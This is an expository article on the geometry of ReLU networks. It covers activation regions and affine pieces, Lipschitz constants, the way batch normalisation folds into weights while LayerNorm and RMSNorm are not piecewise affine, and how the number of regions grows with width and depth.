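# Piecewise-affine neural networks and Lipschitz constraints: what can be proved about ReLU networks without layer normalisation

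## What does it mean for a neural network to be piecewise affine?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers without looping back. An affine layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, which gives Wx + b. Training adjusts the entries of W, called weights, and the entries of b, called biases. A chain of affine maps is itself an affine map, so networks apply a nonlinear function between affine layers to represent more than affine maps. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which applies relu(t) = max(0, t) to each number separately. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces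 negative numbers with zero.

A network made only of affine layers and ReLUs is piecewise affine. Its input space (the set of all possible input vectors) splits into finitely many polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes that may extend to infinity, and on each polyhedron the network equals a single affine map. Neighbouring maps agree where their polyhedra meet, so the network is continuous. Many papers call this property "piecewise linear". Algorithms can handle affine maps and polyhedra exactly, so it is possible to prove statements about every input in a region, whereas testing covers only a sample. Certain normalisation layers destroy this structure. The structure also doesn't limit how steep the pieces can be, which is what the Lipschitz constant measures.

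### Fixing the activation pattern

A ReLU network with L affine layers applies a ReLU step after each layer except the last. The first layer computes z_1 = W_1 x + b_1, the ReLU step turns this into h_1 = relu(z_1), the next layer computes z_2 = W_2 h_1 + b_2, and so on up to the output f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L. Each entry of h_1, ..., h_{L-1} is the output of one hidden unit.

A hidden unit is on when the number entering its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. An "on" unit multiplies that number by 1, an "off" unit multiplies it by 0. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, wrote the ReLU in just this way, as a 0/1 indicator times its own input. For a whole layer the indicators form a diagonal matrix D_1, with a 1 in the places of the units that are on and a 0 everywhere else. Then h_1 = D_1 z_1, and substituting gives

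z_2 = W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 D_1 W_1) x + (W_2 D_1 b_1 + b_2).

Repeating the substitution through all the layers gives

f(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} ... D_1 W_1 x + c,

where the constant c gathers up the bias terms.

So far this only rewrites the network, because the D matrices depend on x. But they can take only finitely many values. An activation pattern records which hidden units are on and which are off, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns. When the pattern is fixed, the right-hand side is an affine map with one matrix and one constant.

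The inputs that share a pattern are those that satisfy N linear inequalities, one per hidden unit, and they form the pattern's activation region. A first-layer unit is on if its row of W_1 times x, plus its bias, is positive, and off otherwise, so either state gives a linear inequality in x. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, z_2 is an affine function of x by the formula above, so each second-layer unit adds another linear inequality, and the same step works for each later layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives this induction in full. Each inequality defines a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), so every activation region is a convex polyhedron, though some of its boundary faces may belong to a neighbour.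 Every input has exactly one pattern, so the regions fill the input space without overlapping.

The formula also shows why the pieces meet at their edges. If the patterns of two neighbouring regions differ in a single unit, their affine maps differ by z(x) times a fixed vector, where z(x) is the input to that unit's ReLU. On the shared boundary z(x) is zero, so the two maps agree there.

### A network with seven activation regions

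A network with two inputs and three units is small enough to take apart completely. Let

a = relu(x1), b = relu(x2), output y = relu(a + b - 1).

Write s_a, s_b and s_y for the three switches, each 1 when its unit is on and 0 when it is off. Multiplying out the matrices gives y = s_y s_a x1 + s_y s_b x2 - s_y. The gradient, the vector of rates at which the output changes with x1 and x2, is therefore (s_y s_a, s_y s_b). Three switches allow eight patterns, and inputs exist for seven of them:

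| Units on | Activation region | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| a | 0 < x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| b | x1 ≤ 0, 0 < x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| a, b | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| a, y | x1 > 1, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 - 1 | (1, 0) |
| b, y | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 1 | x2 - 1 | (0, 1) |
| a, b, y | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | x1 + x2 - 1 | (1, 1) |

The missing pattern has y on while a and b are both off. With a and b off, y's ReLU receives 0 + 0 - 1 = -1, so y cannot be on. Unreachable patterns are common. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in a two-unit network for the exclusive-or problem, where the fourth pattern would need the sum of the two inputs to be both at least 0 and at most -1.

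The seven regions form four affine pieces, where an affine piece is a maximal connected set on which the network is one affine function. When y is off, the output is zero whether or not a and b are on, so the first four rows of the table join into one piece, given by x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The formulas on the four pieces are 0, x1 - 1, x2 - 1 and x1 + x2 - 1.

The boundary of the last unit, where y switches on, consists of the points where relu(x1) + relu(x2) = 1. Where x1 is negative, a is off and the condition is x2 = 1, a horizontal line. This line reaches the vertical axis at (0, 1), where a switches on. The condition becomes x1 + x2 = 1, so the line turns 45 degrees and slopes down to (1, 0). There it crosses the horizontal axis and b switches off. The condition becomes x1 = 1, so the line turns another 45 degrees and continues straight down forever.

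The same thing happens in larger networks. The boundary of a first-layer unit is a hyperplane, which generalises a straight line to any number of dimensions. A later unit has what Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a "bent hyperplane". They prove that, except for a negligible set of weights, it follows a single hyperplane inside each activation region of the layers before it, and so can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. Bending allows a single unit's boundary to enclose a region. For example, a unit that takes relu(x1), relu(-x1), relu(x2) and relu(-x2) as inputs, with weights 1 and bias -1, has a diamond-shaped boundary around the origin with its corners on the axes. Sattelberg and colleagues plotted the boundaries in each layer of a small network trained to distinguish a disc from the ring around it.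 The first-layer boundaries were straight lines, those in later layers bent at lines from earlier layers, and the output boundary was a polygon.

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows a flat slice through the 4,096-dimensional input space of a five-layer network that distinguishes photographs of Egyptian cats from those of tabbies. The slice passes through three training images and contains an enormous number of tiles. The boundary between the two breeds is one hyperplane from the last layer, which the four earlier layers fold repeatedly.

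### Regions and pieces

Many papers conflate activation regions with affine pieces. Hanin and Rolnick point out that activation regions are always convex, while affine pieces need not be. Up to boundary points, every affine piece is a union of activation regions, so there are never more pieces than regions. In the example above, the regions merged because a whole layer (of one unit) was off, but regions can also merge through a coincidence in the weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different pieces.

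All four pieces of the three-unit network are convex, but the pieces of a ReLU network need not be. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with six hidden units that computes max(-x2, min(0, -x1)). This network has seven activation regions. Two of them have no area, because they are the left and right halves of the horizontal axis, where the units that receive x2 and -x2 are both off. The function has three affine pieces. The piece where the output is -x2 fills a 225-degree wedge, so it is not convex. Cutting it into convex parts brings the total number of pieces to at least four.

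The number of "linear regions" in that network depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions across some twenty papers, which give counts of 7, 5, 4 or 3 for this network. The first definition counts all activation regions, and the second counts only those of full dimension. The third counts the fewest convex polyhedra that can divide the input space so that the network is affine on each. The fourth and fifth count connected pieces, taken as open sets or closed sets. The sixth counts the sets of all inputs that share a formula, connected or not. Confusing these definitions has caused small errors in published lemmas and in one counting algorithm. The two most important notions are the activation region, which depends on how the network is built, and the affine piece, which depends only on the function the network computes.

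### Folding and splines

A second example has one input and two units:

relu(x) + relu(-x) = |x|.

For positive x, only the first unit is on and the slope is 1. For negative x, only the second is on and the slope is -1. No input turns both on. If a unit counts as on only when its pre-activation is above zero, both are off at x = 0, and that point is an activation region of its own. The function still has only two affine pieces, which meet at x = 0.

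The absolute value folds the number line in half, mapping x and -x to the same point, so a later layer receiving |x| gets the same input for both. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) bases its account of depth on this folding. Applying the absolute value to both coordinates of a plane folds its four quadrants onto one. Any pattern of pieces that later layers create on that quadrant then appears four times in the original plane, and a further fold multiplies the number of copies again.

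Pascanu and colleagues had started this line of work the year before. They proposed comparing deep networks with shallow ones that have the same number of hidden units by counting the pieces each could use to approximate a curved target. As they cautioned, the slopes of these pieces cannot be chosen independently, because all the pieces come from the same few weight matrices with different units switched off. They saw this as an advantage, because a deep network with so many independent pieces would grossly overfit its training data.

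Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk connected the subject to an older branch of mathematics in *Mad Max* (2018). A spline is a function assembled from simple pieces that join up, and engineers have long fitted splines to data. An affine spline uses affine pieces. The connection runs through the maximum: relu(t) is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and t, and a layer of ReLUs is a stack of such maxima. Composing the layers yields an affine spline on the whole input space, which Balestriero and colleagues write as

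f(x) = the sum over all tiles ω of (A_ω x + c_ω) · 1[x lies in ω].

Here A_ω is the product of W and D matrices derived above, c_ω is the matching constant, and the bracket equals 1 on the tile and 0 off it. The network therefore computes a spline, but fitting that spline directly is impractical, as Balestriero and colleagues explain. Even with one input, choosing where to put the breakpoints is a hard combinatorial problem, and nobody has a clear way of extending free breakpoints to two inputs, let alone thousands. A network sets the tiles and slopes together through its weights, which gradient descent can adjust. The drawback is that the tiles are specified only indirectly. For more than two layers, the formulas for the tiles' maps and the angles of the folds become unwieldy.

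### Other layers and activations

The derivation used few properties of the ReLU, and it also works for many other components. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) relies on the fact that composing continuous piecewise affine functions, adding them, or stacking them into a vector gives another such function.

A convolution, the standard layer for images, slides one small set of weights across the image. It is an affine map whose matrix has many zeros and repeated entries. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small patch. Instead of recording which units are on or off, we record which entry is largest in each patch. This is again determined by linear inequalities, and D becomes a 0/1 matrix that selects the largest entries. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so where the block computes Ax + c, the sum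 is (I + A)x + c, with I the identity matrix. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of zeroing them, so the zeros on the diagonal of D become 0.01. A maxout unit computes several affine functions of its input and returns the largest value. For example, one unit can compute |x| as max(x, -x).

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for activation functions with any number k of straight pieces. Each unit has k possible states, D holds the slope for each unit's current state, and the constant term includes a vector of intercepts. The paper's networks end in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise affine. This has little effect on the analysis, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order. The predicted class therefore depends only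 on the scores that enter softmax, and on each polyhedron those come from an ordinary linear classifier.

Goujon and colleagues also list batch normalisation, after training, among the components that keep a network piecewise affine. Other normalisation layers behave differently. They also recall the converse, that every continuous piecewise affine function of d inputs with a single output can be computed by a ReLU network with at most ⌈log2(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For two inputs, that is two hidden layers. ReLU networks and continuous piecewise affine functions are therefore the same class of functions, although the network for a given function may have to be wide.

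Networks with smooth activations are generally not piecewise affine. The older sigmoid and tanh functions are curved, and so are two popular replacements for the ReLU, Swish and GELU. Swish multiplies t by 1/(1 + e^(-t)), and GELU multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Both stay close to relu(t), and Swish never differs from it by more than about 0.28. But the factor multiplying t changes gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the ReLU's jumps, so the slope changes with every small change in the input. Barring accidental cancellations, the network is not exactly affine on any region. Balestriero and colleagues note that a probabilistic version of the spline theory covers Swish. That version replaces the hard switch with a soft one, so there is no longer a finite list of affine maps that an exact proof could check one by one.

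### Slopes and the Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with the gradient of output i in row i. The Jacobian of an affine map Ax + c is A. A ReLU network is affine inside an activation region, so its Jacobian there is the product W_L D_{L-1} ... D_1 W_1, which stays constant until some unit switches.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's Euclidean length. It equals the matrix's largest singular value. For a network with one output, the Jacobian has a single row, and its spectral norm is the Euclidean length of that row.

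The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that

||f(x) - f(x')|| ≤ L ||x - x'||

for all inputs x and x', where the double bars denote length. It caps how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. The constant is global if x and x' range over the whole input space and local if they stay within some stated set.

The global Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest spectral norm among the Jacobians of its full-dimensional activation regions. The straight segment from x to x' passes through finitely many regions, and within each one the output changes by at most that region's spectral norm times the length of the segment inside it. The total change is therefore at most the largest norm times the distance from x to x'. No smaller constant works, because two inputs in the region with the largest norm attain this bound if they differ along the direction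 its Jacobian stretches most. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses this fact to find the constant by searching over activation patterns.

The Lipschitz constant of each example is the length of its longest gradient. The gradients of the three-unit network are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with lengths 0, 1, 1 and the square root of 2, so its constant is the square root of 2, about 1.41. The network attains this rate between (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the output rises from 1 to 3 over a distance of about 1.41. Inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the local constant is 0 because the output does not change there. For |x|, the slopes are 1 and -1, so the constant is 1.

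A network's Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure distance. Much work on adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier) measures an input change by its largest coordinate change. By that measure, the three-unit network has Lipschitz constant 2, because raising both inputs by 1 can raise the output by 2.

On the boundary between two regions the Jacobian may not exist, but automatic differentiation software still returns a value there, which can be wrong. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives an example. The function 2x - relu(x) + relu(-x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0, so at x = 0 it returns a slope of 2. The point x = 0 is an activation region of its own, with both units off, and the matrix for that pattern does not describe the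 function on any interval. This is why only full-dimensional regions count towards the Lipschitz constant.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that such false slopes cannot occur when the units' boundaries are in general position. This condition rules out coincidences such as two units of a one-input network switching at the same point. The networks that fail it form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely satisfy it. Networks built by hand often fail it, as in the |x| example, where both units switch at zero. PyTorch's rule gives a slope of 0 there, which is harmless because it lies between the true slopes on either side.

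## What happens to the pieces when a normalisation layer is added?

Deep networks are hard to train when the numbers inside them grow or shrink from layer to layer, so most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale those numbers to a standard range. Image networks often use batch normalisation, and language models mostly use LayerNorm or RMSNorm. All three divide by a measure of spread. The pieces remain polyhedra if the divisor is a stored constant, because the layer is then affine, but not if the network computes the divisor from each input, which makes the layer curved.

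### The three formulas

Batch normalisation treats each hidden unit separately. During training, a network processes its examples in small groups called mini-batches. Let z be the number that would enter a unit's ReLU for one example, and let m and v be the mean and variance of that number over the mini-batch. Batch normalisation replaces z with

γ (z - m) / sqrt(v + ε) + β.

Training adjusts the gain γ and the shift β, which start at 1 and 0. The small constant ε, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero. The layer keeps running averages of m and v during training, then uses those averages for every input afterwards.

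LayerNorm treats each example separately. It takes a vector x of n activations, computes the mean μ and the variance s² of those n entries, and replaces each entry x_i with

γ_i (x_i - μ) / sqrt(s² + ε) + β_i.

RMSNorm skips the mean, and usually the shift:

γ_i x_i / sqrt((x_1² + ... + x_n²)/n + ε).

Neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm stores any statistics, so both work the same way during and after training.

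### Folding batch normalisation away

With stored statistics, batch normalisation multiplies each unit by a constant and adds another. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, write out how this merges with the affine layer before it. Let M and V be the stored means and variances, and let A be the diagonal matrix with entries γ / sqrt(V + ε). If the affine layer computes Wh + b, the two layers together compute

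A(Wh + b - M) + β = (AW)h + A(b - M) + β.

This is a single affine layer with weight matrix AW. For example, a unit might compute 3x1 - x2 + 2, with stored mean 4, stored variance 25, gain 10 and shift 1. Ignoring ε, the multiplier is 10/5 = 2, so the result is 2(3x1 - x2 + 2 - 4) + 1 = 6x1 - 2x2 - 3. If the normalisation comes after the ReLU instead, it merges with the next affine layer in the same way.

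The folded network computes exactly the same function without a normalisation layer, so it has activation regions and affine pieces like any other ReLU network. Any calculation that uses the weights has to use the folded ones. In the example, folding doubles the length of the unit's weight vector, so a bound based on the original weights would be wrong.

Only part of LayerNorm can be folded into the adjacent affine layers. Subtracting the mean is a linear map, and the gain and shift merge with the next affine layer, but the division remains because the divisor depends on the input. RMSNorm, for example, divides (3, 4) by about 3.54 and (0.3, 0.4) by about 0.354, so no single matrix can replace the division for both inputs.

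### Why LayerNorm is not piecewise affine

A function can be piecewise affine without being affine, as the ReLU is, so the input-dependent divisor alone does not rule out that the normalisation layer is piecewise affine. The proof has two cases. In both, y = x - μ is the centred input, and all the gains are nonzero.

Suppose first that ε = 0, so that LayerNorm divides the centred input y by its standard deviation. Multiplying y by a positive number then leaves the output unchanged. Now suppose that LayerNorm equals an affine map Ax + c on some full-dimensional polyhedron. From any interior point x, a small step along y only rescales the centred input, so the output stays the same and Ay = 0. Adding the same small number to every entry of x also leaves the output unchanged, so A sends the all-ones vector to zero. As x varies over the polyhedron, the vectors y and the all-ones vector together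 span the whole space, so A = 0 and LayerNorm is constant on the polyhedron.

With three or more entries, LayerNorm has a different output for every direction of y, so it has infinitely many outputs, which finitely many constant pieces could not produce. With two entries, at gain 1 and shift 0, the only possible outputs are (1, -1) and (-1, 1). LayerNorm is then constant on each of two half-planes but jumps between them, so it is still not a continuous piecewise-affine function.

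Now let ε be positive. Choose a centred vector u with variance 1 and follow the line x = tu. Coordinate i of the output, leaving out gain and shift, is

u_i t / sqrt(t² + ε),

and its slope is u_i ε / (t² + ε)^(3/2). Along any line, a piecewise affine function has constant slope on each of finitely many intervals. This slope changes continually as t moves away from zero, so no interval is straight wherever u_i is nonzero. The same calculation works along the direction y from any other input, which means that LayerNorm is not affine on any open set, however small.

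RMSNorm is not piecewise affine, even on two entries. With ε = 0 and gain 1, it maps (1, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.41). An affine map would send the midpoint of the inputs, (0.5, 0.5), to the average of these outputs, (0.71, 0.71), but RMSNorm sends it to (1, 1). Every output has length 1.41, so the straight segment between the two inputs becomes a quarter of a circle. No part of that arc is straight, so RMSNorm is not affine on any part of the segment, however short.

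The boundaries of later units curve as well. After a LayerNorm without ε, a ReLU unit with weight vector w and bias b switches where w·y = -bs, where y is the centred input and s is its standard deviation. Because s is the square root of a sum of squares, this boundary is generally a cone rather than a hyperplane unless b is zero. A method that lists polyhedra and solves linear inequalities on each therefore cannot represent these regions exactly. LayerNorm's fixed output scale also changes how a network extrapolates.

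### LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant

Losing the polyhedra does not rule out a Lipschitz constant. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, derives LayerNorm's Jacobian, with the gain set to 1, as

1/sqrt(s² + ε) × (I - y yᵀ / (||y||² + nε)) × (I - 1 1ᵀ / n),

where the bold-looking product 1 1ᵀ is the n-by-n matrix of ones. The last factor removes the mean from a vector. The middle factor shrinks the component along y and leaves perpendicular components alone. Neither can lengthen a vector, so the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most 1/sqrt(s² + ε), which is never more than 1/sqrt(ε). When all entries of x are equal, s and y are both zero, and the Jacobian stretches every centred vector by exactly 1/sqrt(ε). This is therefore the Lipschitz constant itself, about 316 for ε = 0.00001. With other gains, multiplying by the largest absolute gain gives a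 Lipschitz bound.

Published bounds can be much looser. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, measure changes by the largest coordinate and derive a bound of nearly n/sqrt(ε) at gain 1. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, use n/sqrt(ε), which is about 243,000 for a layer of width n = 768. The factor n is unnecessary when changes are measured by Euclidean distance.

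The worst case of 316 occurs only when the entries of x are almost identical. When the entries have a standard deviation of 1, LayerNorm stretches small changes in x by a factor of at most about 1. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor can reach about 95.

With ε = 0, LayerNorm has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two inputs with the same mean and centred parts δu and -δu get arbitrarily close as δ shrinks, but LayerNorm rescales both centred parts to full size, so the outputs point in opposite directions and stay a fixed distance apart. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from the Jacobian, whose entries go to infinity as the standard deviation goes to zero. It also reports that a single LayerNorm could destabilise training unless the step size started small, and attributes this to the lack of a Lipschitz constant. Its replacement, CenterNorm, subtracts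 the mean and multiplies by n/(n - 1), without dividing by the standard deviation. CenterNorm is an affine map, so it could be merged completely into an adjacent affine layer.

### Does normalisation restrain a network or make it more sensitive?

Than argues that normalisation reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of normalisation layers. The argument starts from the product bound, which multiplies the spectral norms of all the weight matrices. Than shows that some unnormalised ReLU networks attain this bound. Batch normalisation with stored statistics multiplies each unit by a further 1/sqrt(V + ε), where V is the stored variance. If V is large, this factor is less than 1, and twenty such layers contribute twenty such factors to the product.

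Than trained a ten-layer ReLU network and ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs to check whether variances are large in practice. The variances in several layers rose far above 1 during training. In ResNet18, which has 20 batch-normalisation layers, the combined reduction factor was about 10^-25. The paper then uses this reduction to derive faster training and better performance on new data.

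That number warrants caution. The same paper puts the product of ResNet18's weight norms at around 10^50, so even after the reduction the bound would be near 10^25, far too large to prove anything useful. The two figures are also linked. Doubling the weights in front of a batch-normalisation layer doubles the standard deviation of its input, and the division cancels the change (apart from ε). Large weights and large variances can therefore reflect the same arbitrary choice of scale. Than also leaves out the gain, which multiplies each of these factors and which training can increase, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

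For a batch-normalisation layer, Than takes the Euclidean length of the list of multipliers, but the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry. With 100 units that each have a multiplier of 0.2, the paper's formula gives 2 instead of 0.2. The resulting bound is still valid, but looser. The problem with LayerNorm is more serious. The global bound uses the smallest possible value of sqrt(s² + ε) over all inputs, which is sqrt(ε), so each LayerNorm multiplies the bound by 316, and ten of them multiply it by 10^25. LayerNorm reduces the bound only on a restricted set of inputs where the spread stays large at every LayerNorm, and this has to be proved for the set in question.

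Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They study batch normalisation that recomputes its statistics from the current batch. The input is a whole batch, written as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, and then rescales every column to length 1. The network has no ReLUs. They prove that, for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal matrices gives a Lipschitz constant of at least C e^(cm), where C and c are positive and do not depend on m. Every weight matrix has spectral norm 1, so these norms do not reveal the growth.

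The mechanism involves rank, the number of linearly independent columns. Suppose a batch has two columns that are almost equal. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with multiples of their sum and their difference. The difference is tiny, but normalisation stretches it to length 1. Now suppose a second batch is almost identical to the first, but its columns are exactly parallel. Every combination of them is also parallel, so rotating and rescaling cannot create a second direction. The two batches therefore end far apart.

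The general proof uses a score that is 0 for a rank-deficient batch and 1 for a batch with perpendicular columns. While the score is not yet close to 1, some orthogonal matrix followed by normalisation multiplies it by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. A full-rank batch that starts exponentially close to a rank-deficient one can therefore become well spread after m layers. Setting the smallest singular value of the starting matrix to zero gives a second batch, which remains rank-deficient through every layer. A matrix is at least its smallest singular value away from any matrix of lower rank, so the final outputs for the two batches differ by at least a fixed amount.

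The proof omits ε, so the stretching of a tiny column has no upper limit, and even one layer has an infinite Lipschitz constant on suitable inputs, just as LayerNorm does. Including ε limits how much each layer can stretch, so stretching beyond that limit takes more layers. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion also holds with ε, but they write out the proof only without it. They extend the proof to layers that subtract the mean and to ReLU networks. The ReLU extension sets every shift to 2, which keeps all the units on, and the next layer's mean subtraction removes the 2.

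The experiments suggest that such pairs of batches are unusual. Sensitivity grew exponentially with depth for specially constructed pairs, but stayed nearly flat for pairs of nearby batches chosen at random, even at the 95th percentile.

They then looked for the rank effect in trained image classifiers, including a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, by adding four kinds of noise of equal strength to the images. Noise that changed only an image's singular values, and so introduced no new directions, did much less damage than independent noise on every pixel. On two simpler image datasets, networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate under weak noise, then lost accuracy more abruptly than matching networks without it as the noise grew stronger.

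These results fit the theory only loosely. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch of examples, but the noise experiments measured the rank of a single image's pixel grid, and the two ranks have little to do with each other. Noise that shifted whole rows or columns of pixels was also harmful, though it often left the measured rank unchanged or lowered it. The paper also does not state whether the classifiers used batch statistics or stored ones during these tests.

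The two papers' results are mathematically compatible. Both depend on the factor 1/sqrt(v + ε), which shrinks differences when the variance v is large and magnifies them when it is small. Than derives upper bounds for fixed statistics and assumes large variances. Soleymani and colleagues prove a lower bound for the worst choice of weights and batch, where one direction has almost no variance and the statistics change with the input. The results conflict only when read too broadly, with Than's taken to show that normalisation makes networks smooth and Soleymani and colleagues' that it makes them unstable.

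The theorem of Soleymani and colleagues does not settle what happens once the statistics are frozen. A frozen network treats each example separately, and changing an input no longer changes the divisor. The network can still be very steep, for instance if a stored variance is tiny, but then the folded matrix AW has a large spectral norm, so the steepness can be detected from the weights. For a finished network, it is sensible to fold the normalisation into the weights and bound the Lipschitz constant of the result.

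### How batch normalisation moves the regions during training

Folding shows that batch normalisation does not let a ReLU network compute any new functions. Batch normalisation can still influence which function training finds. Qi, Wei and colleagues study this by fixing one mini-batch and examining where a layer's units switch on.

Let u be the input to the layer, ū its average over the mini-batch, and w and b a unit's weights and bias. The unit's average before normalisation is w·ū + b. Subtracting it cancels b, and the unit switches where

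w·u = w·ū - (β/γ) sqrt(v + ε).

The hyperplane is therefore parallel to one through the centre of the batch, shifted by some multiple of the batch's spread. At the start of training β is 0, so all the layer's hyperplanes pass through the centre. Without batch normalisation, each hyperplane's position depends on its bias, and for any weights there are biases that keep every hyperplane out of the neighbourhood of the data.

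The number of regions near the data depends on how the lines cross, as well as on how many pass nearby. In two dimensions, 128 lines through one point make only 256 regions, while 128 lines in general position can make 8,257. For lines in general position, the number of regions in a window is one, plus the number of lines that cut it, plus the number of crossings inside it. Once training gives the units slightly different shifts, the common crossing point splits into many separate crossings close to the data.

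Qi, Wei and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalisation on three two-dimensional classification problems and counted every region in a window around the data. They used the stored statistics, so these are regions of the finished, foldable network. The counts are averages over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Regions without batch normalisation | Regions with batch normalisation |
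|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 of width 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two Moons | 1 of width 128 | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random Uniform | 1 of width 128 | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 of width 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 3 of width 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 5 of width 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 |

For the single-layer networks of width 128, at least 95% of the difference came from extra crossings rather than extra lines reaching the window. The paired networks had the same counts before training because batch normalisation did almost nothing while its stored statistics still had their starting values.

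This has not been proved in general. The comparison depends on two hypotheses. The first is that batch normalisation increases, on average, the number of hyperplanes that cut the window, and the second is that it increases the average number of intersections inside the window. On MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the first held in all three hidden layers tested, for every window radius of at least 0.01. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the second only in two dimensions. They have no direct evidence about places where three or more hyperplanes meet, which also contribute to the count when the input has thousands of dimensions.

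## How many pieces are there, and how do they fit together?

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N activation patterns, but many of them do not occur for any input. With one hidden layer, a simple formula gives the number of activation regions. Adding layers can increase that number exponentially, but rarely does in trained networks.

### One hidden layer

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, so the regions of a one-layer network are the parts into which n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space. Suppose the hyperplanes are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point. Let R(n, d) be the number of regions, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d - 1, and the earlier ones cut it into R(n - 1, d - 1) parts. Each part splits one existing region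 in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n - 1, d) + R(n - 1, d - 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and the recursion then gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n. Three lines in a plane make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The third line crosses the other two at two points, which divide it into three parts, so it turns four regions into seven. The eighth pattern is missing because the lines enclose a triangle, and no point lies beyond all three of its sides at once.

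When n is at most d, the sum equals 2^n and every activation pattern occurs. When n is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the count is close to n^d / d!. Training moves the hyperplanes but doesn't change the count unless it moves them out of general position.

The same counting step works for deeper networks, except that the boundaries can bend. A new unit in the last layer adds one region for each piece into which the existing boundaries cut the new unit's boundary. Gaines and Bi (2026) give an example in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* with three units in the first layer and one in the second. The second-layer unit's boundary is a closed ring around the triangle formed by the three first-layer boundaries. It splits each of the six outer regions in two, making 13 regions, whereas a fourth straight line would have made only 11.

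### How depth multiplies the pieces

The tent map is

T(x) = 2relu(x) - 4relu(x - 1/2).

Between 0 and 1/2 only the first unit is on, and T rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. Between 1/2 and 1 both units are on, so the slope is 2 - 4 = -2 and T falls back to 0.

Applying the map twice produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises to 1 and falls back to 0. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls from 1 back to 0, and T(T(x)) rises and falls again. The two tents have four pieces in total, with slopes 4 and -4. Each further application doubles the number of pieces and their steepness, so after k applications the interval from 0 to 1 contains 2^k pieces, each with slope 2^k or -2^k.

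At k = 10, the network has ten hidden layers of two units each and produces 1,024 pieces, each with a slope of magnitude 1,024. A single hidden layer of 20 units could produce at most 21 pieces, because each unit adds at most one breakpoint. To match the deep network on this interval, a single hidden layer would need 1,024 units, with one for each of the 1,023 breakpoints and one more to set the initial slope.

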